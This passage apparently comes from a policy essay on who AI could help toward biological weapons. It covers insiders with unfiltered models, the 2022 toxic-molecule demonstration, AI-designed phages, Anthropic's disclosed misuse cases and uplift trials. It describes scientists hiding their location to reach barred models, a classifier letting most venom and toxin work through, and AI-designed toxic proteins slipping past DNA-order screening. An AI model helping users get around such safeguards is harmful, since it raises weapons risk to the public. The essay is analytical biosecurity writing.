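The remaining part of the argument concerns people inside AI companies whom the public safeguards don't cover. These companies make versions of their models without the usual safety filters, called "helpful-only" models, partly to measure the most dangerous things a model can do. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, warn that this practice substantially increases the potential for misuse by staff. They name bioweapons development among the catastrophic harms that insiders could cause.

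Staff also get new models first. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for about six weeks before the public heard of it in April 2026, and OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it in 2023. During that time, an employee may have access to a more capable model than anyone outside the company. Staff with enough access could also steal the weights and pass them on.

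Although insiders' access is well documented, there is little evidence that they have misused it. The review of Anthropic's contractors, for instance, found nothing clearly concerning. Most people at AI companies also have no laboratory, so Ben, the contractor who grades chatbot answers, would face the same practical obstacles as any other novice. He would be more dangerous working with Ana, since between them they would have the unfiltered model, the laboratory and the skill. Such conspiracies made up about 10% of the cases in one database of insider crimes that Bunn and Sagan cite, though nuclear security experts tend to dismiss the possibility.

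Outsiders can't easily judge how well AI companies guard against insider threats. Laws in California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. But Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies report on insider threats to regulators in confidence, because publishing the defences could help a malicious employee. This is sensible, but it means the public has to trust the companies and their regulators.

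### Grievance, recruitment and infiltration

Malicious insiders come to attack in different ways, and AI would probably not help them all equally. INSA's *Categories of Insider Threats* notes that there is no standard set of categories. According to Air University Press' *Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan's book distinguishes among self-motivated people, people whom others recruit or coerce, and infiltrators.

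A disgruntled insider turns against an employer or the world after starting the job. In the study of computer sabotage, 92% of cases followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal or demotion. Schouten calls these insiders "grievance collectors". They often act alone, so they have no colleague to ask about the parts of the work they don't know. AI would plausibly help them the most, though nobody has shown this.

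A recruited or coerced insider serves someone else's plan. The Northern Ireland bank robbery shows that even loyal people will help a criminal who has kidnapped their family. According to Sørensen, Islamic State tried to recruit scientists and technicians from the United States, France, Britain and Belgium. Sørensen worries that if AI replaces many laboratory staff, more trained people will have lost the careers that gave them a reason to refuse recruiters, but calls this conjecture. AI could also make experts less valuable to recruiters, because a group that gets its expertise from a model might need only someone with a key to the freezer room.

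An infiltrator takes a job in order to attack. Vetting before hiring matters most against infiltrators, because their behaviour at work need not change. It can be hard to tell an infiltrator from someone who changes later. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and was under arrest in Yemen by 2010, accused of involvement with al-Qaeda. He had called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels", and apparently none of them reported it. Bunn and Sagan don't suggest that he took the jobs to attack the plants.

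Employers can miss an insider threat if they look only for people who fit set categories. US guidance for laboratories gave three examples of an insider threat: an impostor, a person under coercion or manipulation, and someone who has been through a life-changing event. Culp observes that none of these matches the psychiatrists' finding that Ivins had a lifelong preoccupation with revenge.

### Do experts need AI at all?

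Whoever sent the anthrax letters did it without AI. This complicates using the letters to argue about AI, because it suggests that the people most able to carry out an attack are also those who need a model least. The letters are good evidence that insiders can be dangerous, but they are no evidence that AI makes insiders more dangerous or that restrictions on a chatbot would have stopped the attack.

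The usual reply is that nobody is an expert in everything. Sørensen notes that the US biological weapons programme, which President Nixon ended in 1969, employed microbiologists, veterinarians, engineers, chemists and statisticians. A microbiologist acting alone lacks most of those skills. A model that supplied them could let one person attempt what used to take a team, without accomplices who might refuse or go to the police.

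AI might also increase the maximum harm an insider could cause. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, and Culp asks whether regulators would have accepted light supervision if an insider had killed 5,000 with a contagious agent. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can help experts use biological tools to generate and test far more designs.

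Much of this reply is a forecast. Sørensen says that current models don't replace a research team, and that the Danish assessment judges they are not close to doing so. For now, an expert can expect more limited help, such as faster troubleshooting and advice on unfamiliar steps. That could still matter to someone who lacks only one step, but an employer monitoring the laboratory would have a better chance of stopping them than an AI company monitoring the chatbot.

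## The case that ordinary research and company work is the source

The arguments about outsiders and trained insiders both start with someone who wants to hurt people. Another view is that the danger can begin earlier, with scientists and companies who mean no harm. In their ordinary work, they design a molecule, train a model or publish a dataset for a good reason, and it turns out to be useful for a weapon. Vetting would not catch these people because they have nothing to hide, and there would be no good reason for a chatbot's filters to block them.

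Ordinary work can only supply something an attacker lacks, because a weapon still needs someone who means to use it. The importance of this view depends on how close such work comes to a usable weapon and who can obtain the results.

### The 2022 drug-discovery demonstration

The best-known example comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that looks for drugs for rare and infectious diseases. In 2020, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the organisers of a Swiss conference on new technology and the threat of chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to test this with their own software.

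The company had a model that proposes new molecules and normally avoids toxic ones. The team set it to seek toxic ones instead, and in under six hours it produced 40,000 candidates. These included a notorious nerve agent, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which the software predicted would be even more toxic. Urbina said that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The company had already used the model to look for Alzheimer's treatments that act on the same target in the body as the nerve agent.

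Nobody made any of the molecules. Ekins and Urbina wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program, and decided not to narrow the list or test any of the molecules. They published a paper in 2022 with Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of the Swiss laboratory that hosts the conference, but withheld details of the method. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they were right to stop there, saying that once they could show the threat was real, "their obligation was not to push it any further".

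Before the invitation, the company's researchers had not realized that their tool could be misused to design poisons. "The thought had never previously struck us", they wrote, as quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). They had spent decades using computers to improve health, and nobody in their field had trained them to think about weapons.

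The demonstration is limited evidence for this view, though, because the team repurposed the model deliberately, as a warning. It shows how easily a company could turn its work to harm, but not that ordinary work tends to lead to harm by itself.

### What carries over from chemistry to biology

The demonstration was about chemical weapons, although coverage often conflates them with biological weapons. A September 2026 Japanese article in MIT Technology Review is headlined *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to biological weapons"), but its second half is about the 40,000 toxic molecules.

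A nerve agent is a small molecule that can't reproduce, so the harm it does is limited by how much of it someone can make and release. A virus makes copies of itself, so a small amount could do far more damage, but it is much harder to design. Kovac, in *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, explains that the genes in even a simple virus interact in complex ways, and that a single mutation can stop the virus from working. The speed of the 2022 demonstration is therefore poor evidence that AI could design a new pathogen in an afternoon. It is somewhat better evidence about toxins, which count as biological weapons but, like nerve agents, don't reproduce.

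The lesson about people carries over more easily to biology, because biologists also build medical tools that could be used to cause harm, and they may be just as unlikely to think about it. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind researcher who said that the information an AI system uses to make a vaccine can also help to "create a bioweapon".

### From a list to a weapon

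One objection is that a list of candidate molecules still has to be turned into a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice". Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* also warns against overreacting, because designing a drug is complicated and takes many steps. The molecules' toxicity is also uncertain. King's College London's announcement described all 40,000 as "highly toxic", but this was the software's prediction and nobody tested it.

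Elana Fertig, a computational scientist at Johns Hopkins University, replied that producing so many candidates so quickly could still help someone make a weapon faster. The 2022 team also pointed out that many companies make chemicals to order, with few checks on what they make.

The objection is convincing against the claim that six hours of computing brings a stranger close to a weapon. It is less convincing for a drug company, where the same list would be much more useful because staff turn promising designs into real substances as part of their jobs. But people made nerve agents long before AI, so a company that wanted one would not need new designs.

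Ouagrham-Gormley concluded that regulation could be premature until someone shows that the technology readily helps people develop weapons. But a full demonstration would mean making something very close to a weapon, and Wolpe thought the team was right not to do that. Regulators will probably have to decide on weaker evidence.

### The AI-designed viruses of 2026

In a study published in August 2026, scientists at Stanford University and the non-profit Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Some of these could kill bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus the team had modelled them on. The purpose was medical. Kovac notes that drug-resistant infections kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States, and a mixture of different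 phages could be harder for bacteria to resist than a single one.

The new viruses are no danger to people. They are more than 90% similar to known phages, and the developers had kept viruses that infect plants or animals, including humans, out of the training data. But Pappas writes in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses* that these precautions were "largely voluntary". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, found the team's restraint reassuring but saw "no guarantee" that every other scientist would be so careful. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist in Barcelona quoted in the same piece, was less worried. He considered the risk lower than with ordinary chatbots because few of the designs work and scientists have to test them one by one.

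About one design in 20 worked, and a university laboratory was able to test 300 of them. This low success rate offers more protection against outsiders than against insiders. It is a good reason not to worry much about novices, who can't test any designs, but it is less reassuring about trained teams.

In a commentary published alongside the study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, called the choice of training data "commendable" but warned that other people could partly undo it by training the models further. They left open how easy this would be and how much difference it would make. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, they argued that the ability to write viral genomes with AI now exists but "the governance to safely steer it does not." They wanted new oversight from national and international health bodies.

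Others emphasise what the study did not do. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, written by engineers who work on vaccines and health security, points out that the study "does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus". One of the models also did badly when its developers tested it on proteins from viruses that infect humans, which suggests that leaving data on such viruses out of its training had worked. The engineers still want stronger safeguards before more dangerous capabilities appear, as does Guerra (2026), who calls for several layers of defence in *Newly created viruses are a warning*.

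Kaelber (2026), who uses AI in bioengineering, says in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that AI tools already outperform experts at certain design tasks. But the tools can't invent a virus from nothing, and their users still need physical supplies. Kaelber criticises both people who expect AI to invent a virus that ends civilisation and biologists who think it will add nothing to what the best humans can do. On this view, the best defence against AI-designed viruses is largely the same as the defence against natural ones, which is to prepare for pandemics of known viruses.

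Much of this disagreement is about how soon the technology will improve, and the phage study can't settle that. Allison Berke, who works on AI and security at RAND, told Pappas that researchers don't have "a great sense" of how fast the ability to design viruses is progressing. They also don't know whether a model could work out a dangerous virus from general data about related ones. If it could, leaving out the most dangerous data would be a much weaker safeguard.

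### How ordinary work could go wrong

An experiment can produce something more dangerous than the scientists intended. AI could make such surprises more likely, because it lets people design things they don't fully understand. García Ojalvo observed that the phage study doesn't help explain why some genomes work and others fail. Half of the working phages had also picked up mutations, according to Simon Jackson, a phage researcher in New Zealand, so they were not exactly what the models had designed. Such changes matter little in phages, which infect only bacteria, but could be serious in a virus that infects people. There is no public case of AI leading to an unexpectedly dangerous human pathogen.

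Scientists can also release something that helps an attacker. Evo 2, one of the models used to make the phages, is open to everyone, though its developers at least considered the danger before releasing it. According to Bettelheim and Owens, researchers from six universities complained that developers often release new biological models without even basic safety assessments. If Ana, the university researcher, published a model trained on her laboratory's data, a stranger could download it years later, making her an unwitting insider. One proposal, tiered access to the riskiest data, would restrict what such models could be trained on.

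Published papers raise the same problem. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched about 52,700 biology preprints (papers posted online before peer review) by keyword and found 2,361 matches. They then used an AI model to screen the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent matches, and it flagged 23.2% of them for dual-use or governance concerns. If the remaining matches are similar, the flagged papers would make up only about 1% of all the preprints.

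Even the 1% is doubtful, because a second AI model gave much lower scores on average and human experts did not check the results on a large scale. Sharma and colleagues caution that a flag shows neither bad intent nor the ability to cause harm, and some of the flagged work had clear public health aims. The study is reasonable evidence that sensitive information appears in open papers, but it doesn't show that any of it would help an attacker.

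Laboratory accidents are the form of harm least connected with weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises an expert roundtable, covers both accidental releases and deliberate misuse. AI could make accidents more common by increasing the number of experiments. Turner, of the University of Virginia, describes a February 2026 announcement that OpenAI's GPT-5 had designed and run 36,000 biological experiments with the company Ginkgo Bioworks. The count alone doesn't show whether any of the experiments were dangerous, and automation might also make some work safer by keeping people away from it.

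### Has a company done this on purpose?

No company is publicly known to have used AI to turn its own research into a biological weapon. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals came closest to deliberately repurposing its research, but it worked on chemicals, did not make any of them, and disclosed the work publicly.

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of case in September 2026, when it said it had disrupted five attempts to use its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses, which gives an organism a new or enhanced property. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic linked the cases to "state actors of concern" and said they were not evidence of an imminent threat. The cases are evidence that some dual-use research is worrying, but they don't show that a business turned its own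 work into a weapon.

The lack of a known case is only weakly reassuring, because a company that did this would hide it and outsiders would be unlikely to find out. The 2022 team recommended a hotline for reporting people who develop toxic molecules for anything other than treatment, which suggests that colleagues with suspicions had no obvious place to report them. But a drug company has little to gain from a weapon and could lose everything if someone found out, even before any legal liability. Deliberate repurposing by a whole company is therefore probably rare, and an employee acting alone is a more plausible danger.

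### Should researchers publish such demonstrations?

The 2022 team published to give other drug companies a "wake-up call". Its members also briefed the White House's science office, and Lentzos hoped the work would be a "useful springboard" for policy. BMJ Group's *Developments in AI designed viruses* makes a similar case for newer research. It acknowledges the potential for misuse but argues that scientists must do this research in the open.

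A public warning may also reach people who want a weapon. The 2022 team withheld its method, which makes the work harder to copy, but an attacker still learns that the idea works, at least on a computer, and that it takes only a few hours. The bird flu research raised the same concern, but this demonstration had no medical purpose to weigh against the risk, only its value as a warning.

The team's surprise supports both sides. If specialists had missed the danger for decades, their colleagues needed to hear about it, but some potential attackers may have missed it too. Still, someone looking for a poison is more likely to think of using such a tool to find one than a scientist looking for a medicine is. Drug companies therefore probably learned more from the paper than attackers did, though nobody has measured either effect.

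Publishing a weakness is easier to defend when someone can fix it. Pappas reports that in 2025 Microsoft found that some AI-designed toxic proteins could get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders, and rushed out software patches that reduced the problem. The 2022 demonstration had no equivalent patch, and its published recommendations were limited to slower measures, such as better ethics training for students and more control over who uses the models.

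Berke said US lawmakers seem to be waiting for a "shocking demonstration" of what AI can do in biology before they act. If so, their inaction may encourage researchers who want regulation to produce more alarming results than earlier teams did, and those results could also be more useful to an attacker.

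## The case that state-backed scientists fit neither route

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, published in Time, Hersman and Nelson (2026) criticise the field's focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". They welcome AI companies' attention to pandemics, but argue that states and organised terrorist groups remain "dangerously under-examined". They also object that testing whether a model could help cause a pandemic reveals little about whether it could help with other weapons, because making a chemical weapon or using a germ that doesn't spread between people involves different steps. They consider these smaller attacks more likely, and warn that they could still kill many people.

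They attribute the gap partly to governments and AI companies having different information. Governments hold classified intelligence about states and terrorist groups but can't see how people use AI models, while AI companies can see that use but lack the intelligence. This may help explain why the companies plan for a novice, since doing so doesn't require classified information.

Hersman and Nelson gave no example of a state using AI to work on biological weapons. Anthropic published five possible examples in September 2026, though experts disagree about whether they qualify. None of the five involved a terrorist group. The closest case to that in the company's report was in northern Yemen, where, according to McPhillips in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, people apparently linked to the Houthi movement used Claude to develop missile guidance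 software. The biological cases are therefore relevant only to the neglect of states.

### Five cases from one company's records

Anthropic believed that no private company had published evidence of this kind before. The users in all five cases were working scientists, and the company withheld their names, countries and institutions. It wrote that it did "not assert that they intended harm".

| Field | Who used Claude | Institution | What Claude contributed | Did the classifier block it? |
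|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (gain-of-function) | Virologists, through a platform that served dozens of life scientists | A military research institute, with a state-sponsored grant | Nothing on the grant application, but later some editing of research write-ups | Yes for the application, no for the editing |
| Virology (gain-of-function) | One researcher, over several weeks and thousands of messages | Not named, but apparently credible | Mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis | It kept the work to the company's weakest models |
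| Virology | One customer of a reseller that had more than a dozen | A state-associated infectious disease laboratory | A complete grant application in about an hour | No |
| Venoms | One researcher | A state-supported research programme | Help with a catalogue of venom molecules and software to design new ones | Mostly not |
| Toxins | One researcher | A national public research programme | Help with redesigning toxins on a computer and writing progress reports | Mostly not |

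In every case the users disguised who or where they were, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in their countries.

Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases. In the case involving the military institute, it also worked with partners to shut down the networks that had supplied access, and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator returned within days. Anthropic's classifier, built with novices in mind, let most of the venom and toxin work through before the bans, so headlines saying Anthropic "blocked" the attempts are only partly right.

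Anthropic said it banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from a country where the company doesn't allow it. It did not say that their biology work broke any rule. The same requests from a scientist in a permitted country might not have led to a ban.

Claude probably helped most by drafting an entire grant application, for which it supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. But a proposal is a small part of a research project, and this one was explicitly about weakening a virus. Anthropic was concerned that the same knowledge could help someone keep a virus harmful or make it worse.

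Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but the company did not say how many. McPhillips, writing for CNN, described all 35 as involving "potentially concerning activity", which makes a mostly reassuring result sound alarming. The search also had no comparison group. Virologists at American universities study dangerous viruses too, and a similar search of their accounts might find as much dual-use research.

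### Inside the laboratory but outside the AI system

These scientists are insiders in their own laboratories. One of the virologists appears to have had virus samples, and the grant application Claude drafted described high-containment facilities. But they are outsiders to Anthropic, more so than the general public, because the company doesn't let anyone in their countries open an account.

Like a state-backed scientist, Ana, the university researcher, has a laboratory and no special access to an AI model. But her university would want to stop her if she wanted to hurt people, while a state weapons programme would want her to build the weapon. Vetting, stock records and watchful colleagues protect the public only if the institution is not seeking a weapon itself. A state programme would vet its staff for loyalty and discretion, and anyone worried about an experiment would have to report it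 to the people who had ordered it.

Controls on outsiders also work poorly against state-backed scientists. Some actors don't need commercial DNA suppliers, as Guerra points out, and others have enough expertise to design dangerous pathogens without AI. A state can afford both its own DNA supply and the expertise. Checking who the user is, as Anthropic's preferred remedy of trusted access does in part, wouldn't help much either. The check would confirm that a real scientist works at a real institute. Anthropic would then have to judge the institute and the government behind it, and it is badly placed to do that alone.

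Anthropic has one advantage over governments because scientists tell Claude about their work. In the toxin case, the researcher's progress reports revealed details of a national research programme. The company argues that AI developers are gaining a view of such work that even governments lack. In the case of the military institute, Anthropic passed its findings to the authorities, which is a small version of the exchange that Hersman and Nelson want. But this exchange works only while foreign scientists keep using American models, and every ban gives them a reason to switch to a model that nobody in Washington can observe.

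### Scientists who did not know they were making weapons

A scientist may work in a weapons programme without knowing it. Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation, ultimately aimed to create, produce and weaponise biological material. According to Anthropic's brief account, it employed thousands of researchers, and most of them assumed they were doing basic or defensive science because nobody had told them the overall goal. Ken Alibek, a microbiologist who became its first deputy director and defected to the United States in 1992, described colleagues who learned the real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle.

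Most of Biopreparat's researchers were therefore unwitting insiders, deceived by their own employer. An employer can do this by dividing a large project into pieces that each have a plausible medical or defensive purpose, so that only someone who sees all the pieces together knows what they are for.

An AI company would see a weapons program's work one piece at a time. If Biopreparat's staff had had chatbots, most would have asked honest questions for what they believed were good reasons. Neither an interview about their intentions nor a character check would have found anything wrong. Anthropic says that users who openly state a harmful aim are usually not very sophisticated.

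Biopreparat shows that a government can hide a weapons programme from most of the people working in it, but it isn't evidence that this happened in any of the five cases. The comparison is also easy to overuse, because no scientist can prove that their government has no secret plans for their work. If a possible unwitting role were enough to justify suspicion, everyone who studies a dangerous disease would be under suspicion.

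### Weapons programme or ordinary science?

Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence at the Pentagon under President Obama, read Anthropic's report before its release. He called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Weber thinks that Russia, China and North Korea still develop banned biological weapons, and that the United States must therefore keep its most capable models away from their researchers. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, also read the report early. She saw real-world evidence in it that "bad actors" were covertly trying to use AI to build pathogens.

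Both went further than Anthropic, whose head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. Klein was concerned that a military institution was doing gain-of-function work at all.

Others doubt that even military involvement is a strong sign of weapons work. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who said it was impossible to tell what relationship, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. The pathogens in the cases already make people ill in various parts of the world, so there are good reasons to study them. Military involvement is also common. The US military pays for research on infectious diseases that could threaten its troops, and a new agreement could move up to $2 billion to the Pentagon from the National Institutes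 of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Treating military funding alone as grounds for suspicion would therefore implicate many American biologists.

State funding is an even weaker sign, because governments pay for a large share of academic biology almost everywhere. The link to a state was also clearer in some of the five cases than in others. According to an NBC News passage that Common Dreams reprinted, Anthropic suspected government or military ties, deliberate concealment, or both.

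Concealment looks more damning, but Koblentz thought it could mean either a secret programme or scientists who wanted the best tools for their careers. An unnamed expert in AI and biosecurity told Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the help that their American and European colleagues already get. Concealment is also hard to interpret because Anthropic bars entire countries, so everyone there who uses Claude has to hide their location, whatever they are working on.

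Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 biologists in barred countries use Claude and ten of them work for weapons programmes. All 1,000 hide their location, so knowing that one of them hides it leaves the chance that this person is a weapons scientist at 1%. A more specific sign would be more useful, such as the toxin researcher's request that Claude keep the identities of the agents vague in official progress reports. If half of the weapons scientists and only 5% of the others made a similar request, the chance for a person who made one would rise to about 9%. That is enough to justify an investigation, but the person would probably be innocent.

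An investigator would then need the kind of evidence Koblentz listed, such as the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and independent signs that the country has a weapons programme. Anthropic may hold some of this, but it published very little. It had a good reason, since naming scientists who may be innocent could endanger them. Still, readers have to rely on one company's interpretation of what its users typed, in cases the company chose to describe.

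David Stiefel works on biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit. In NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, Stiefel sensibly urges readers to "neither dismiss these findings nor overreact to them". But Stiefel also finds "clear evidence" that some people will try to misuse AI, a stronger claim than Anthropic was willing to make. Stiefel is encouraged that the company disrupted the activity, although one of the operators soon returned. The cases better support the narrower claim that scientists doing state-supported dual-use research want American models and will go to some trouble to get them.

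### Deterring states

If Weber is right about the weapons programmes, the next question is whether anyone can keep AI from them. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), published in October, summarises an argument from an August RAND report that trying to do so mostly won't work. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state has to be deterred, which means persuading it that an attack would not be worth it. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) identifies the RAND report's lead author as Steph Guerra, who also wrote about the AI-designed phages.

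Guerra's team sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and biology research nearly matches America's. The team found that groups driven by ideology are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter, while states are hard to disrupt but easier to deter. A small group depends on things that other people can refuse to supply, but it may not care about retaliation. A government has its own scientists and laboratories, but it has cities, an army and an economy to lose.

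The team proposed nine defences to restrict dangerous information, cut off materials, detect misuse early or deter attackers. According to ScholarPeer, several would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build. The team considered only attacks about ten times as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic or worse. This excludes most of the smaller attacks that Hersman and Nelson consider more probable, so a government that followed RAND's plan could still leave the gap they describe. The report also provides no evidence that states are likely to attack, because it is a plan and not a forecast.

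Deterrence can work by threatening punishment or by making an attack look futile, and Guerra recommends both in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Early warning systems and forensic science could trace an engineered outbreak to its source, so an attacker would expect to be caught. Vaccines and a rapid response could contain the outbreak, so an attacker would expect to gain little, which is called deterrence by denial. Guerra argues that denial works only if countries demonstrate their abilities in public, for instance by stopping natural outbreaks abroad.

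Threatening punishment is a weaker deterrent than denial, which means making an attack less likely to succeed. The FBI needed years to trace the anthrax letters, even though the laboratory was American, and a hostile government would not give investigators access to its laboratories. Anthropic adds that the deliberate release of a virus that already circulates in nature would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak. A state that expects this uncertainty has less reason to fear retaliation. Denial avoids this problem because a vaccine works whether or not anyone identifies the attacker.

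In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that punishment and denial are both becoming inadequate, because AI and cheaper DNA technology are giving more people abilities that only states once had. They want to reduce adversaries' confidence that an attack would succeed, grow or bring a strategic advantage. That is close to what Guerra means by denial, so the disagreement may be largely about names. Kaelber, who also puts pandemic defence first, doubts that stronger safeguards on chatbots would hold off biological threats as they might cyberattacks, because chatbots are not the most important AI tools for biological design.

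Deterring a state from using a weapon is also different from deterring it from making one. Paxton and Yassif note in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* that the Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited both since 1975. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and ran Biopreparat anyway. A government might build such a weapon with no plan to use it first and still cause a disaster if the germ escaped. One person quoted in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) was most worried about "an accidental release from a deliberate program". The threat of retaliation can prevent such an accident only if it persuades the government not to start the programme.

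States have also had their own reasons for restraint. The US think tank CNAS (2024) considered large-scale biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. A germ that spreads easily can spread back to the country that released it. If AI made biological weapons easier to control, that restraint would weaken, and preventing attacks would depend more on deterrence. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) call for more research on deterrence, among other subjects, in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*.

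Restricting AI models still has some value, despite the case for deterrence. When Anthropic's classifier limited one virologist to the company's weakest models, the researcher got mostly clerical help, where a stronger model might have given expert advice. Weber's policy would probably slow a weapons programme somewhat, though the programme could turn to other models. Most of the burden would probably fall on scientists doing ordinary civilian work.

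## Whether AI helps novices or experts more

The case for putting outsiders first depends on AI giving novices skills that normally take years to learn, while the case for insiders depends on it filling the last gaps for people who already have most of those skills. Both could be true, but researchers know much more about AI's effect on novices than on experts.

### How researchers measure uplift

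An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model with people who don't. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, the groups should be similar except for their access to the AI. Careful researchers also preregister the trial, which means recording in advance which result will be the main one, so that they can't pick the most striking one afterwards.

Whether novices or experts benefit more from AI can depend on whether the gain is measured as a ratio or as a difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises novices' success rate from 1% to 3% and experts' from 60% to 80%. The novices' rate triples and the experts' rises by only a third, but AI adds two successes per 100 novices and 20 per 100 experts. Both of the main trials with novices emphasise ratios, which can make a small gain look large when the initial success rate is very low.

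### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far of novices doing practical work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers brought 153 people, mostly undergraduates, into a working laboratory in Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks of relevant practical experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five standard laboratory tasks, with goals but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

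AI made no detectable difference to the preregistered main result. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of those rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The trial is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. The researchers chose the number of participants assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

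The secondary results mostly favour AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest difference was on a task that 69% of people completed with AI and 55% completed without it. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the completion rates were 80% and 63%. That difference was statistically significant, but the researchers made many comparisons, so one could easily appear significant by chance. AI users also tended to get further before they stopped. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

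The 1.4-fold improvement that commentators often quote from this trial comes from an analysis that the researchers added later because so few people had finished. It pools the tasks and estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical one by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For completing all three core tasks, the same method gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Both intervals include 1, which would mean that AI has no effect.

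Even a modest gain at each step can compound over a long project. In an earlier example, AI doubled a novice's chance of success at each of five steps, which made overall success 32 times as likely. If AI multiplied each chance by 1.42 instead, overall success would be about six times as likely, but a novice who began with a 0.001% chance of overall success would still almost certainly fail.

Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second week and the eighth, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without AI became more convinced that they were missing out. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't tell when an answer is wrong and don't know what to ask next. The participants may also have been bad at using AI. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model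 a picture of their work. But people who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The result suits those companies, which is a reason for some caution. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the staff who scored the work did not know which participants had used AI.

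### Novices at a computer

A trial published the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. It gave 57 people biology questions and computing problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

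On three of the four test sets with results from experts, novices with AI also beat experts who had the internet but no AI. This comparison probably favors the novices, because they had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The design was also looser than in the laboratory trial. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions. The researchers did not randomise them, and each person alternated between working with and without AI. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47, who could program and had a background in science or engineering, to work with or without AI. Some participants had experience of testing AI models, so they may have been better at using them than most novices.

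AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not using the models as well as they could have. The same may have been true in the laboratory. If people learn to use AI better, uplift could grow even without better models.

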